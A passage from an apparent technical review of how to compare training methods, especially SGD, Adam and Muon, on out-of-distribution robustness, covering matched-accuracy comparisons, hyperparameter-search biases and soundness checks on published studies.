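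To reduce the problem, an experimenter can compare models whose in-distribution (ID) accuracy is near the top of both methods' ranges and check that they have similar training lengths and regularization. If the methods' best ID accuracies are far apart, no such pairs exist, and a comparison at equal accuracy uses models that nobody would choose.

The search algorithm also affects the average within a bin. Naganuma and colleagues used Bayesian optimization guided by ID validation accuracy, and their comparison included all the models trained during the search. Because such a search concentrates on hyperparameters likely to give high accuracy, the models are not an even sample of the hyperparameter space.

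Suppose that, for both methods, two regions of the hyperparameter space give 90% ID accuracy, but one gives 70% OOD accuracy and the other 60%. If the search splits method A's trials evenly between the regions, A averages 65% OOD accuracy. If it puts nine tenths of method B's trials in the second region, B averages 61%. A then appears four points better at equal ID accuracy. More trials may not help, since returning to the first region would not improve ID accuracy. Random search from a fixed space avoids this imbalance but runs more trials in poor regions. After a Bayesian search, an experimenter can average the results within each region and then weight the regions equally. Treating neighboring trials as independent would also make the confidence intervals too narrow.

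### Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

The straight line is not universal. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They found four patterns:

- OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.
- Models have almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies, which forms a vertical line.
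- Every model does badly on the OOD data, which forms a horizontal line.
- There is no clear relation.

In the paper's experiments, OOD accuracy never fell systematically as ID accuracy rose, and ID accuracy was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy among the ID measures tested. The paper therefore still recommends maximizing ID accuracy.

Teney and colleagues did find cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and they attribute the disagreement with Wenzel and colleagues to which models each study sampled. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, they retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For a given pretrained network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose with further epochs. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a penalty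 for relying on the same features as one another. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and pooled all the pretrained networks, the falling pattern disappeared and the models formed a vertical line, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues.

This is also a hyperparameter-search problem. Wenzel and colleagues had preselected four combinations of learning rate and training length that included the best performers for each architecture, so they had few models from the regions where a trade-off might appear. Teney and colleagues also found, without using the diversity penalty, that out-of-distribution accuracy fell to varying degrees as in-distribution accuracy rose on four of five further datasets. Their evidence shows that such trade-offs sometimes occur in real data, but not how common they are.

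Other relations bend. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group made up, for example, 90% of the training data and half of the OOD data. Accuracy on the minority group followed a curve against accuracy on the majority, and the curve bent more when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors. With those proportions,

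ID = 0.9·(majority accuracy) + 0.1·(minority accuracy)

OOD = 0.5·(majority accuracy) + 0.5·(minority accuracy)

A model with 95% accuracy on the majority and 45% on the minority has 90% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy. A model with 92% on the majority and 72% on the minority also has 90% ID accuracy, but 82% OOD accuracy.

Matching in narrow bins remains valid when the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is curved or falling, since it makes no assumption about the shape. A curve does undermine a straight-line baseline, because models in the middle of the range will lie on one side of the line and models at the ends on the other. In wide bins, a falling relation reverses the bias, making the method with lower ID accuracy appear more robust. For example, if OOD = 160 − ID, a method averaging 98 in distribution will average 62 on shifted data, while one averaging 92 will average 68.

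When the pattern is vertical, matching models by ID accuracy leaves most of the variation in OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found Camelyon17 models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracies ranged from about 50% to 95%. If the standard deviation among matched models were 15 points, ten independent models per method would give a standard error of 6.7 points for the difference between methods. Reducing that error to one point would take 450 models per method.

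Label errors can also break the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can become negative when the data has both label errors and many irrelevant features, and proves conditions under which a linear classifier has a large OOD error.

### What a tight line can hide

More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual OOD test sets can reveal the failures that robust training methods should prevent. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they searched these test sets for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For the Terra Incognita wildlife photographs, it was 0.89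 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

The search was designed to find negative correlations, so finding some is not surprising. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against chance by choosing the subsets with one group of models and testing them with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The subsets show that the correlation can be negative in part of a test set even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy closely follow a line across the whole set. They do not show that a deployed model would encounter data concentrated in such a subset. Two methods with equal effective robustness on the whole test set could still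 differ considerably on one of these subsets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make the related argument that a test of reliance on spurious correlations must include a shift that makes those correlations harmful. Under the conditions they derive for such a test, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive relation. Most leading benchmarks show one, so they are poor tests of methods designed to remove spurious correlations. If a method shows no effective robustness on these benchmarks, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would not help under a harsher shift.

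Changing the accuracy measure does not necessarily restore the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies shifts in which the relation between a data source and its labels changes. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy in distribution did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy out of distribution. The comparison used only five runs and could have missed a moderate correlation, but it does not support matching models on worst-group accuracy.

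### Explaining robustness or choosing a method

ID accuracy is itself a result of the training method. Holding it equal removes part of what the method does, which is right for some questions and wrong for others. Since OOD accuracy equals β(ID) + ρ by definition, the raw gap between two models splits exactly into two parts:

OOD_A − OOD_B = [β(ID_A) − β(ID_B)] + [ρ_A − ρ_B]

With the hypothetical baseline used earlier, the 90% classifier in Taori and colleagues' example gains 14.9 points over the 80% classifier from its higher ID accuracy and loses 13.9 from its lower effective robustness, so its out-of-distribution accuracy is one point higher.

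If OOD accuracy is all that matters, someone choosing a model to deploy on the shifted data should compare totals and pick the second classifier. Each method's model should be chosen by a selection rule the deployer could apply, without matching on ID accuracy. Someone asking whether a method helps models cope with a shift, beyond making them more accurate in general, needs the difference in ρ. That difference can also help a team that plans to combine the method with a larger model or more training, provided that raising ID accuracy doesn't much change the method's distance from the line.

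The two questions can have opposite answers in real data. Taori and colleagues evaluated models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. On video frames that differ only slightly from one another, these models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the shifted data than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this difference relative robustness and argue that a useful intervention should improve both measures. For optimizers, the two questions often have nearly the same answer, because thorough tuning tends to make their ID accuracies similar, so β(ID_A) − β(ID_B) is nearly zero.

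## What matched comparisons have found about optimizers

Choi and colleagues found that well-tuned optimizers reach similar in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but the models they train could still differ on shifted data. In the largest early study of that question, Naganuma and colleagues trained over 20,000 models and concluded that adaptive optimizers do worse out of distribution (OOD). Studies from 2026 add Muon to the comparison, but they differ in what they hold equal between optimizers.

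### Five optimizers on twelve tasks

Naganuma and colleagues compared three non-adaptive optimizers (SGD, momentum SGD and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones (RMSProp and Adam) on ten datasets. Seven were the DomainBed datasets, each with one domain, such as the art paintings in PACS, held out for testing. In the eighth, the Backgrounds Challenge, models are trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs with backgrounds taken from other images. The last two are text datasets, in which models predict star ratings from product reviews (Amazon-WILDS) and whether online comments are toxic (CivilComments-WILDS).

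They used a small convolutional network for the digit datasets, ResNet-50 for the other images, and DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, for text. They also repeated Colored MNIST with a ResNet-20 and PACS with a vision transformer, for a total of twelve tasks. They ran only momentum SGD and Adam on these two repeats and on the Backgrounds Challenge, where a single model took 256 GPU hours.

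Bayesian optimization searched for hyperparameters that gave high in-distribution validation accuracy, with 200 to 1,160 trials per optimizer on each of the ten datasets. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² for every optimizer, weight decay from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², the momentum coefficient from 0 to 0.99999, and Adam's β₁ and β₂ from 0 to 0.999. Adam's ε ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, to keep Adam adaptive.

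Adam had at least as many trials as momentum SGD on every dataset except Colored MNIST, and often far more (699 versus 200 on OfficeHome), so a shortage of trials doesn't explain its results.

The sampling scale is a bigger concern. The search started from uniform distributions, not logarithmic ones, so about nine in ten initial learning rates were above 0.001 and fewer than one in a hundred were below 0.0001. Adam usually needs low rates to fine-tune a pretrained network such as DistilBERT. Bayesian optimization can move towards low rates after some of them perform well, but most of Adam's initial rates were too high. Uniform sampling also put about nine in ten initial values of ε above 0.0001, which is 10,000 times the default.

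### Recounting the wins

Under oracle selection, which takes the trial with the best OOD accuracy, a non-adaptive optimizer came first on 10 of the 12 tasks. Several of the leads were tiny, such as 99.43% to 99.29% on VLCS and 89.55% to 89.30% on PACS with ResNet-50. On Amazon-WILDS, the five optimizers' best scores fall on steps about 1.33 points apart, and the non-adaptive lead is one step.

In Naganuma and colleagues' tables, momentum SGD beats Adam on 10 of 12 tasks among models with high ID accuracy, not on 11 as they report. Both counts use the average OOD accuracy of each optimizer's ten best trials by ID accuracy, but the count of 11 compares the best non-adaptive optimizer with the best adaptive one. When momentum SGD is compared directly with Adam, Adam is ahead on Colored MNIST by 10.08% to 10.04%.

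The ten best trials of each optimizer need not have the same in-distribution accuracy, so this isn't strictly a matched comparison. Among trials in the highest bin of in-distribution accuracy, which is the matched version, the non-adaptive optimizers win on 9 of 12 tasks, and so does momentum SGD against Adam alone. If momentum SGD and Adam were equally good and the tasks were independent, momentum SGD would win at least 11 tasks 0.3% of the time, at least 10 tasks 1.9% of the time, and at least 9 tasks 7.3% of the time. The tasks are not fully independent, since two use PACS and two use Colored MNIST.

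Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. SGD's best OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita is 63.21%, but its ten best OOD scores reportedly average 52.22% with a standard deviation of 1.62. Ten scores with that average and spread can't include 63.21%, so the two figures must come from different sets of models.

### One large gap and many small ones

The gaps between optimizers differ in size, which a count of wins doesn't show. The table gives mean OOD accuracy in the highest ID bin, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. The last column gives momentum SGD's lead divided by the typical standard deviation of the two optimizers.

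| Task | Momentum SGD | Adam | Lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 44.79 (6.57) | 23.55 (7.43) | 21.24 | 3.0 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 78.58 (6.07) | 70.86 (6.96) | 7.72 | 1.2 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 74.98 (4.70) | 69.14 (5.61) | 5.84 | 1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 60.38 (2.35) | 57.74 (3.10) | 2.64 | 1.0 |
| DomainNet | 57.40 (3.10) | 56.05 (1.41) | 1.35 | 0.6 |
| Amazon | 52.20 (1.49) | 51.32 (1.83) | 0.88 | 0.5 |
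| VLCS | 96.81 (2.96) | 94.49 (6.59) | 2.32 | 0.5 |
| PACS, vision transformer | 87.07 (5.52) | 85.17 (7.67) | 1.90 | 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 42.22 (8.33) | 40.76 (8.06) | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | 19.62 (7.35) | 21.70 (7.66) | −2.08 | −0.3 |
| Colored MNIST, small network | 12.86 (4.66) | 16.12 (7.98) | −3.26 | −0.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 87.84 (5.27) | 94.43 (1.91) | −6.59 | −1.7 |

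CivilComments is the only task on which the two optimizers' models barely overlap. Its OOD score is the accuracy on the worst group of comments, with groups defined by the demographic identities they mention. There are only two classes, so a score of 24% means the model is systematically wrong about that group.

The gap may come from a more extreme decision threshold in Adam's models rather than from worse features. Most comments in the dataset are not toxic, so a model that rarely predicts "toxic" can have high average accuracy and still fail on a group of toxic comments. If the threshold is the cause, adjusting it might close much of the gap. Comparing the optimizers' errors on toxic and non-toxic comments separately would test this explanation.

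On most other tasks, switching between models trained with the same optimizer matters about as much as changing the optimizer, or more. Comparing enough models can still show that a small average difference is real, but trials from a Bayesian search are not independent evidence.

The best-matched result comes from a side experiment on PACS, in which momentum SGD and Adam had almost identical ID accuracy (96.79% and 96.78%). With ordinary training, momentum SGD was 3.1 points ahead out of distribution (87.03% against 83.94%), although Adam's accuracy on this dataset varied by nearly six points with the random seed. The lead was much smaller with objectives designed for shifted data, at 0.01 points with invariant risk minimization, 0.15 with CORAL and 0.85 with VREx.

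A similar side experiment on Amazon-WILDS included AdamW. AdamW and momentum SGD both had an average OOD score of 53.33%, while Adam's was 52.67%. AdamW rescales each parameter's step as Adam does, so adaptivity itself probably did not cause Adam's lower score.

### Increasing, linear and diminishing returns

Naganuma and colleagues found three relations between ID and OOD accuracy, and the differences remained on the probit scale:

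- Increasing returns. OOD accuracy rises faster as ID accuracy gets high. They saw this on PACS and the other domain generalization datasets except DomainNet.
- Linear returns. OOD accuracy rises at a steady rate, as on DomainNet.
- Diminishing returns. Beyond some point, further gains in ID accuracy bring almost no gain in OOD accuracy, as on CivilComments.

The relation suggests whether a last round of tuning is worth the effort, and it affects how far to trust the gaps in the table. Where returns increase, bins ten points wide can produce a large false gap. PACS has this problem, and its lead falls from 7.7 points in the bin to 3.1 when the ID accuracies are nearly identical. On CivilComments the curve is almost flat at the top, so differences in ID accuracy inside the bin can't explain a 21-point gap.

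### Why Colored MNIST goes the other way

Colored MNIST has random label errors as well as misleading colors. Naganuma and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so a model that relies only on digit shape can reach at most 85% accuracy.

They attribute the adaptive optimizers' better results to overfitting. Adam reached 100% training accuracy, which requires memorizing individual images because color and shape together do not predict every training label. As Adam's training accuracy rose, its validation accuracy stayed level and its test accuracy gradually improved, a pattern SGD did not show. Memorizing examples apparently made Adam's models less dependent on color, which helps only because color is misleading in the test domain.

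The tuning may have contributed. On the digit datasets, the search included weight decay for every optimizer except Adam, and weight decay discourages memorization.

But overfitting can't explain the highest score, RMSProp's 89.30% under oracle selection, because shape alone can give at most 85%. The only other clue is color, so the model must have used color in reverse, predicting the class that each color does not indicate in training. Such a model does badly on the training domains. Oracle selection still picked it because the rule doesn't require good ID accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about how adaptive optimizers generalize.

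On this dataset, Adam is ahead with both the small network and a ResNet-20 in the highest bin of in-distribution accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues report that the ranking reverses with the ResNet-20, where momentum SGD scored 11.00% and Adam 10.09%. But those scores are averages over the ten trials with the best in-distribution accuracy, while the small network's scores are from the highest bin.

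Like Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST is an exception. The paper's text groups it with the datasets that favor non-adaptive optimizers, but adaptive optimizers did better on it under oracle selection, among the ten best trials and in the highest bin.

### Muon at equal training budgets

Ruan and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with SGD, Adam and Muon, and language models on web text with Adam and Muon. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur, and the language models on text with artificial typos. In the table, higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

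| Model | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on corrupted images | 31.85% | 28.49% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | Accuracy on corrupted images | 49.22% | 54.12% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Perplexity on text with typos | Not tested | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| GPT-2, 354 million parameters | Perplexity on text with typos | Not tested | 33.64 | 31.92 |

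The largest model was run once, and the others were run three times. On ResNet-18, SGD did slightly better than Muon on blur and on digital corruptions such as image compression.

Muon's features also transferred well. Ruan and colleagues froze the image classifiers and trained a linear classifier on top for each of four new datasets, and Muon had the highest average accuracy in all eight combinations of network and dataset. On satellite images, the three optimizers' accuracies were within about 0.4 points of one another. The gaps were larger when ViT-S was used to recognize car models, with Muon at 46.43%, Adam at 44.75% and SGD at 40.37%. After fine-tuning on instructions, the Muon language models had lower perplexity on all three datasets.

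These experiments match the architecture, data and length of training, but not clean accuracy. Ruan and colleagues do not report clean ImageNet accuracy beside the corrupted scores, so readers can't tell how much of Muon's lead would remain at equal clean accuracy. The ranking of SGD and Adam reverses between the two networks, which may mean only that SGD suits convolutional networks and Adam suits transformers in general.

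The hyperparameter search followed the same procedure for every optimizer, but it was narrow. For ResNet-18, it varied the learning rate and kept weight decay at 0.0001 for every optimizer. Each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If SGD worked best at a learning rate of 0.1 and AdamW, the version of Adam in these experiments, at 0.001, SGD would shrink the parameters a hundred times as much per step. For ViT-S, the search also covered weight decay, so that comparison is fairer.

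Ruan and colleagues connect transfer to effective rank, a measure of how many directions a network's features spread over. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. But Adam's features transferred better than SGD's to the food and car datasets despite having a lower effective rank, so effective rank alone does not predict which features transfer best.

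### What the equal-loss theorem assumes

The same paper proves that Muon can have an advantage at exactly equal training loss. The proof concerns a linear classifier with m groups of n classes each, such as dog breeds within the group "dogs". All classes are equally common, and each has a single input that combines a group feature of strength a with a class feature of strength b, where a ≤ b. Training starts from zero and takes infinitely small steps without momentum. Adam has β₂ = 0, so its updates use only the signs of the gradient.

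Under these assumptions, two numbers describe the classifier's outputs, u for how strongly it separates classes within a group and v for how strongly it separates the groups. Muon and Adam keep the ratio v/u fixed throughout training:

Muon: v/u = √(1 + a²n/b²)

Adam: v/u = 1 + an/b

Adam's ratio is always larger than Muon's. Adam emphasizes separation between groups more and can reach a given loss with a smaller u. The margin (the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score) equals u here because the closest competitor is in the same group. Muon therefore has the larger margin at equal loss. Muon also has the higher effective rank.

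With ten groups of ten classes and a = b, the ratio is about 3.3 for Muon and 11 for Adam. At a training loss of 0.5, the margin is about 4.2 for Muon and 3.0 for Adam. Muon has the same advantage over plain gradient descent, except at extremely small losses.

A larger margin lets a classifier tolerate bigger errors in its output scores, so the theorem proves that two optimizers can reach the same loss with classifiers that differ in a way relevant to robustness. It doesn't show that Muon's models tolerate corrupted inputs better, because the setup contains no corruption or test data. The setup also leaves out ε, momentum and hidden layers.

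### Language-model losses that shift together

Zhang and colleagues found much less room for such differences in language-model pretraining. They define relative generalization invariance between models A and B as

L_A(d) − L_A(d′) = L_B(d) − L_B(d′)

for any two validation tokens d and d′. If one token is harder than another for model A, it is harder by the same amount for model B. Rearranging the equation gives the constant gap between the models that the discussion of matching described.

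Their measures of agreement use about 21 million validation tokens, split into 20,480 batches. If a and b are the lists of batch losses for the two models, the first measure is

r_CCC = 2 Cov(a, b) / [Var(a) + Var(b)]

which is 1 when the batch losses differ only by a constant. The second simplifies to

r_diff = ½ Var(a − b) · [1/Var(a) + 1/Var(b)]

which is then 0. The scores above 0.95 in the discussion of matching were values of r_CCC. After the same 2,000 steps, r_diff was below 0.05 for all five optimizers compared with Adam. The agreement held for other learning rates, momentum values and weight decays, and for Adam and Muon at up to 4.5 billion parameters.

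Optimizers could score very well and still differ noticeably on particular kinds of text, because some text is so much harder than other text. An r_diff of 0.05 means that the gap between two models' losses varies across batches by about 22% as much as the losses themselves do. If batch losses had a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, while Muon's average advantage over Adam after 10,000 steps was only 0.04. The agreement was closer by then, but even a line that explains 99% of the variation leaves a spread one tenth as large as the original, or 0.04 in this example.

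Zhang and colleagues reject the explanation that some text is harder for every model. They trained a model on one validation token at a time and reduced its loss to about 0.001, compared with about 3.4 after normal training, and concluded that very little of the loss is intrinsic to the text. But a model can memorize any single token, so the test does not measure how predictable the token is for a model that learned from other text. Shared difficulty could still account for much of the agreement.

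The training data had a much larger effect than the optimizer. When one model trained on general web text and another on scientific papers or computer code, r_CCC stayed below 0.95 even though both used Adam.

Every model in the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests trained on FineWeb, a web collection. Agreement stayed high on C4, another web collection. It was lower on scientific papers and code, though it generally rose during training, and there was no clear agreement on random tokens. The main OOD tests changed both the optimizer and the attention design, so the optimizer may not be responsible for the drop. However, a comparison of Adam and Muon at 0.7 billion parameters also showed weaker agreement on papers and code. Optimizers may therefore differ more on unfamiliar text than on text like the training data.

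### Muon in adversarial training

Adversarial training changes each training image slightly to make the model fail, then trains on the changed image. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD, AdamW and Muon in this setting. The table shows results for PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under attack on a small validation set.

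| Optimizer | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint | Accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 82.37% | 41.73% |
| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 69.22% | 38.63% |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 85.74% | 43.68% |

SGD's accuracy under attack is 1.95 points higher than Muon's at the best checkpoint and 1.95 points lower at the last one. The best checkpoints, which favor SGD, are the closer match because their clean accuracy is nearly equal. Between the two checkpoints, Muon lost almost no accuracy under attack while SGD lost four points, so Muon is the safer choice for someone who doesn't select checkpoints.

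AdamW had the lowest accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was also roughly 13 to 17 points below the others'. Without a matched comparison, this result may reflect poor training more than a particular vulnerability to attacks.

Yan and colleagues found mixed results on other models. Muon matched or beat SGD on larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. It did worse than SGD but better than AdamW on vision transformers, and worse than SGD on ImageNet.

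Their theory explains little of this. They prove that Muon with weight decay λ keeps each weight matrix's spectral norm (the most the matrix can stretch any vector) below the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. With their λ of 0.0005, the bound is about 2,000 per layer, which is far too loose to predict robustness. They describe the bound as a structural property rather than a tight guarantee.

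### Do these findings conflict?

Ruan and colleagues' typo results fit relative generalization invariance well, though they can look like evidence against it. On text with typos, Muon's loss was lower than Adam's by ln(39.70/37.89), or about 0.05, for both model sizes. On clean text, Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 0.04 to 0.07 with a similar 124-million-parameter model. The gap on text with typos is thus about what a uniform shift in loss would produce. This is only a rough check, because the runs differed and the perplexities are averages, but it gives no sign that Muon's language models are more robust at equal loss.

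The margin theorem is also consistent with the invariance. In the theorem's setup, all classes are interchangeable, so two classifiers with equal average loss have the same loss on every example. The invariance therefore holds exactly, even though the margins differ. Equal losses on clean inputs don't determine how the classifiers perform when the inputs change, so testing robustness requires shifted data.

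The uniform losses in pretraining are harder to reconcile with the 21-point gap on CivilComments. The two results use very different measures, average loss on ordinary text and accuracy on the worst group. The amount of data may matter too. A model that passes many times over a small dataset can fit it in many ways, and the optimizer influences which one it reaches, while a model that rarely sees the same text twice has less freedom in how it fits the data. None of these studies tested that explanation.

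For images, the missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because Ruan and colleagues already have classifiers trained with SGD, Adam and Muon. Measuring the classifiers' clean accuracy, and adding checkpoints or training runs where their accuracy ranges don't overlap, would show whether Muon's lead on corrupted images is more than the result of better overall accuracy.

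## Checking that the ranking is sound

A ranking of training methods may reflect real differences between them, or it may result from a search that missed good settings, a badly trained baseline or luck with random seeds. Soundness checks are meant to detect these faults. Checking the search comes first, because later checks can't fix a comparison in which one method was never run with good settings. Naganuma and colleagues ran many of these checks on their comparison of optimizers, in which momentum SGD beat Adam on most out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks. This section uses their appendices as its running example.

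### Is the best value inside the range?

If the best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, a better one may lie beyond it. An experimenter can check by plotting the score of every trial against each hyperparameter. If the scores still rise towards an edge, the experimenter extends the range on that side and searches again. Choi and colleagues ran a second search when an initial range proved poor. In their final ranges, the best values lay away from the edges for every optimizer. They also published the discarded ranges.

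Naganuma and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against the learning rate and concluded that the good rates lay inside their range of 0.00001 to 0.01. Their search maximized in-distribution accuracy, so plotting that accuracy instead would have been a more direct test. One result suggests that the upper limit did lower SGD's score. On Rotated MNIST, SGD's best score was 90.00% and momentum SGD's was 95.41%. Both had the same learning rate limit of 0.01, but with momentum γ = 0.9, momentum SGD can take steps as long as those of SGD at 0.1. It also helps to plot combinations such as η/(1 − γ), where η is the learning rate, because a combination can be at its limit while each hyperparameter is well inside its range.

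Some search limits are deliberate. Naganuma and colleagues capped Adam's ε at 0.001 to keep Adam adaptive, and raising the cap would have changed the question being studied. With a cap like this, the experimenter should report whether the best ε was near it, because that would mean less adaptive settings performed better.

### Did the trials reach every part of the range?

A wide search range is little use if few trials fall in the part that matters. Naganuma and colleagues published histograms of the learning rates for momentum SGD and Adam, and judged the spread to be reasonably wide. The number of trials per factor of ten is more informative than the overall spread. Adam had 554 trials on CivilComments, the dataset where momentum SGD beat it by the most. If all of those trials had come from the uniform distribution that started the search, only about 5 would have had learning rates below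 0.0001.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched only learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 when they fine-tuned BERT, the larger model that DistilBERT is derived from. One of the most useful reruns would therefore be the search for Adam on CivilComments, this time with learning rates on a logarithmic scale.

### Has the search finished?

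A plot of the best validation score so far against the number of trials can reveal an unfinished search. If one method's curve is still climbing at the end, more trials could change the ranking. Naganuma and colleagues plotted the best OOD accuracy this way, and their curves still rose slightly at the end. They added plots of the error on a logarithmic scale to make the rise visible.

A late improvement doesn't always mean that a search stopped too soon. In a random search of 200 trials, the best one has a 25% chance of being among the last 50. The best OOD accuracy also rises through luck alone as trials are added, as it does under oracle selection. The size of the late gain matters more than whether there was one. If it is close to the gap between the methods, both methods need more trials.

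With Bayesian optimization, the first few trials influence all the later ones, so a poor start could lead the search to the wrong region. On PACS, Naganuma and colleagues started searches for momentum SGD and Adam from random settings and from PyTorch's defaults. With 200 or more trials, the starting point did not affect final performance, so they did not need several searches per optimizer.

Bouthillier and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They repeated each search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, using random search, Bayesian optimization and grid search with slightly shifted ranges, while holding all other randomness fixed. On average, repeating the search changed the results about as much as changing the initial weights. Agreement between two searches on one dataset is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on other datasets.

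Trial counts should also be comparable, because a longer search tends to find a higher best score. On PACS, momentum SGD had 200 trials and Adam had 412. If the trials differed only by normally distributed noise, the extra trials would raise Adam's expected best score by about 0.2 standard deviations, but Adam still lost. On all nine datasets where the counts differed, the optimizer with fewer trials had the higher best OOD accuracy, including Colored MNIST, where Adam won with 200 trials against 342. Unequal counts therefore can't explain the ranking. If the winner had had more trials, the simplest remedy would have been to cut its search to the length of the other and compare again.

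### Is the baseline as good as published results?

A new method can look good because the experimenter trained the baseline badly. Comparing the baseline's scores with published ones can reveal this. Naganuma and colleagues compared their best Adam results with those from DomainBed, which also used Adam and oracle selection.

| Dataset | DomainBed, mean | Naganuma and colleagues, best trial |
|---|---|---|
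| Colored MNIST | 30.0% | 73.92% |
| Rotated MNIST | 96.0% | 96.40% |
| VLCS | 97.7% | 99.36% |
| PACS | 87.8% | 89.30% |
| OfficeHome | 61.2% | 63.12% |
| Terra Incognita | 59.9% | 61.35% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 58.48% |

They took these results as confirmation that their experiments were sound, but a best trial beating a mean is weak evidence. The mean on PACS has a standard error of 0.4 points over three repetitions, which implies that single repetitions had a standard deviation of about 0.7. With that much variation, the best of 412 equally good models should score about three standard deviations above the mean, or 89.9%, so the observed 89.30% could occur without better tuning. The check would have been more informative if it had failed, because something would clearly have been wrong if even the best of 412 trials had fallen short of the published mean.

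It is fairer to rerun the chosen setting with new seeds and compare the average. In Naganuma and colleagues' runs on PACS, Adam averaged 84.65% over three seeds, 3.2 points below DomainBed's Adam result. Momentum SGD averaged 86.89%, also below that result. Oracle selection may explain part of the shortfall, and Adam's average has a standard error of 1.8 points. Still, the averages don't show that Adam was well tuned on PACS, so some of momentum SGD's lead there could come from a weak Adam baseline.

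The check leaves out both text datasets, including CivilComments. For Rotated MNIST, it uses DomainBed's result for images rotated by 0°, although the experiment's description gives 30° as the test domain. When a baseline falls short of its published result, an experimenter can add the published settings to the search as one of the trials.

### Would another training length change the ranking?

With a fixed number of training steps, an optimizer that learns quickly may start to overfit while a slower one is still improving. Naganuma and colleagues tested whether this explained Adam's lower OOD accuracy by comparing average accuracy at an early-stopping point with average accuracy at the end of training. On PACS and OfficeHome, stopping early prevented a loss of accuracy for SGD but made little difference to Adam. On VLCS, further training was, if anything, more likely to help the adaptive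 optimizers. On Colored MNIST, further training lowered Adam's validation accuracy and raised its OOD accuracy.

Stopping earlier would therefore not have fixed Adam's poor results on these four datasets, which did not include CivilComments. The two averages can cover different trials, so the change within each trial would be a cleaner measure. Checking the training loss can reveal runs that were too short, which early stopping cannot do. Naganuma and colleagues raised the limit for Rotated MNIST to 100,000 steps after seeing that the training loss had not fallen enough.

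The gap between optimizers can change greatly with tuning and training length. In *Muon-C*, Qing and Li (2026) compared Adam, Muon and their version of Muon for convolutional networks on image generation. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | FID with equal-sized steps, after 40,000 iterations | FID with each optimizer tuned |
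|---|---|---|
| Muon-C | 9.87 | 3.42 |
| Muon | 22.26 | 3.54 |
| Adam | 51.31 | 3.83 |

The order stayed the same, but Adam's FID went from about five times Muon-C's to 12% above it. The first comparison came early in runs that continued to 400,000 iterations, so longer training may account for part of the change.

### Does the ranking depend on the learning-rate schedule?

The learning-rate schedule is a nuisance hyperparameter, and the best schedule may differ between optimizers. Naganuma and colleagues used a linear decay for the text datasets, then tried four schedules, each with and without warmup (a gradual rise in the rate at the start of training). The table shows the best OOD score found with each.

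| Schedule | Amazon: momentum SGD | Amazon: Adam | Amazon: AdamW | CivilComments: momentum SGD | CivilComments: Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 53.33 | 53.33 | 52.00 | 47.82 | 44.29 |
| Constant, warmup | 53.33 | 52.00 | 53.33 | 47.54 | 44.44 |
| Cosine | 54.67 | 54.67 | 54.67 | 56.98 | 45.40 |
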